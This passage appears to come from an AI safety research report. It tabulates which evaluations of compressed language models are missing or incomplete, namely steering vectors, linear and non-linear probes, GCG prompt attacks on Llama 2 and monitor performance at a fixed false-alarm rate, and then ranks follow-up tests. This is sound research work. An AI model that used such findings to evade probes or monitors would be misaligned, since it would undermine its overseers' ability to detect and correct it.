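| Several directions and strengths | One difference-in-means vector at a time, with no range of lengths and no optimised or random vectors | Missing |
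| Linear probes | Last layer and last token only | Partly done |
| Non-linear probes and interventions | None | Missing |
| Prompt-based attacks | GCG on Llama 2 only | Partly done |
| Usefulness on other tasks | Five datasets for every version of the three main models | Done |
| Effect on monitors | No monitor at a fixed false-alarm rate | Missing |

Stronger steering tests should come first because they could overturn the main result without further training of the compressed models. Longer vectors and the original model's vector are the easiest to try, followed by optimised vectors. If none of these works, non-linear probes and copied activations at each layer could help explain why. The monitor test is just as urgent for a company that relies on monitoring.
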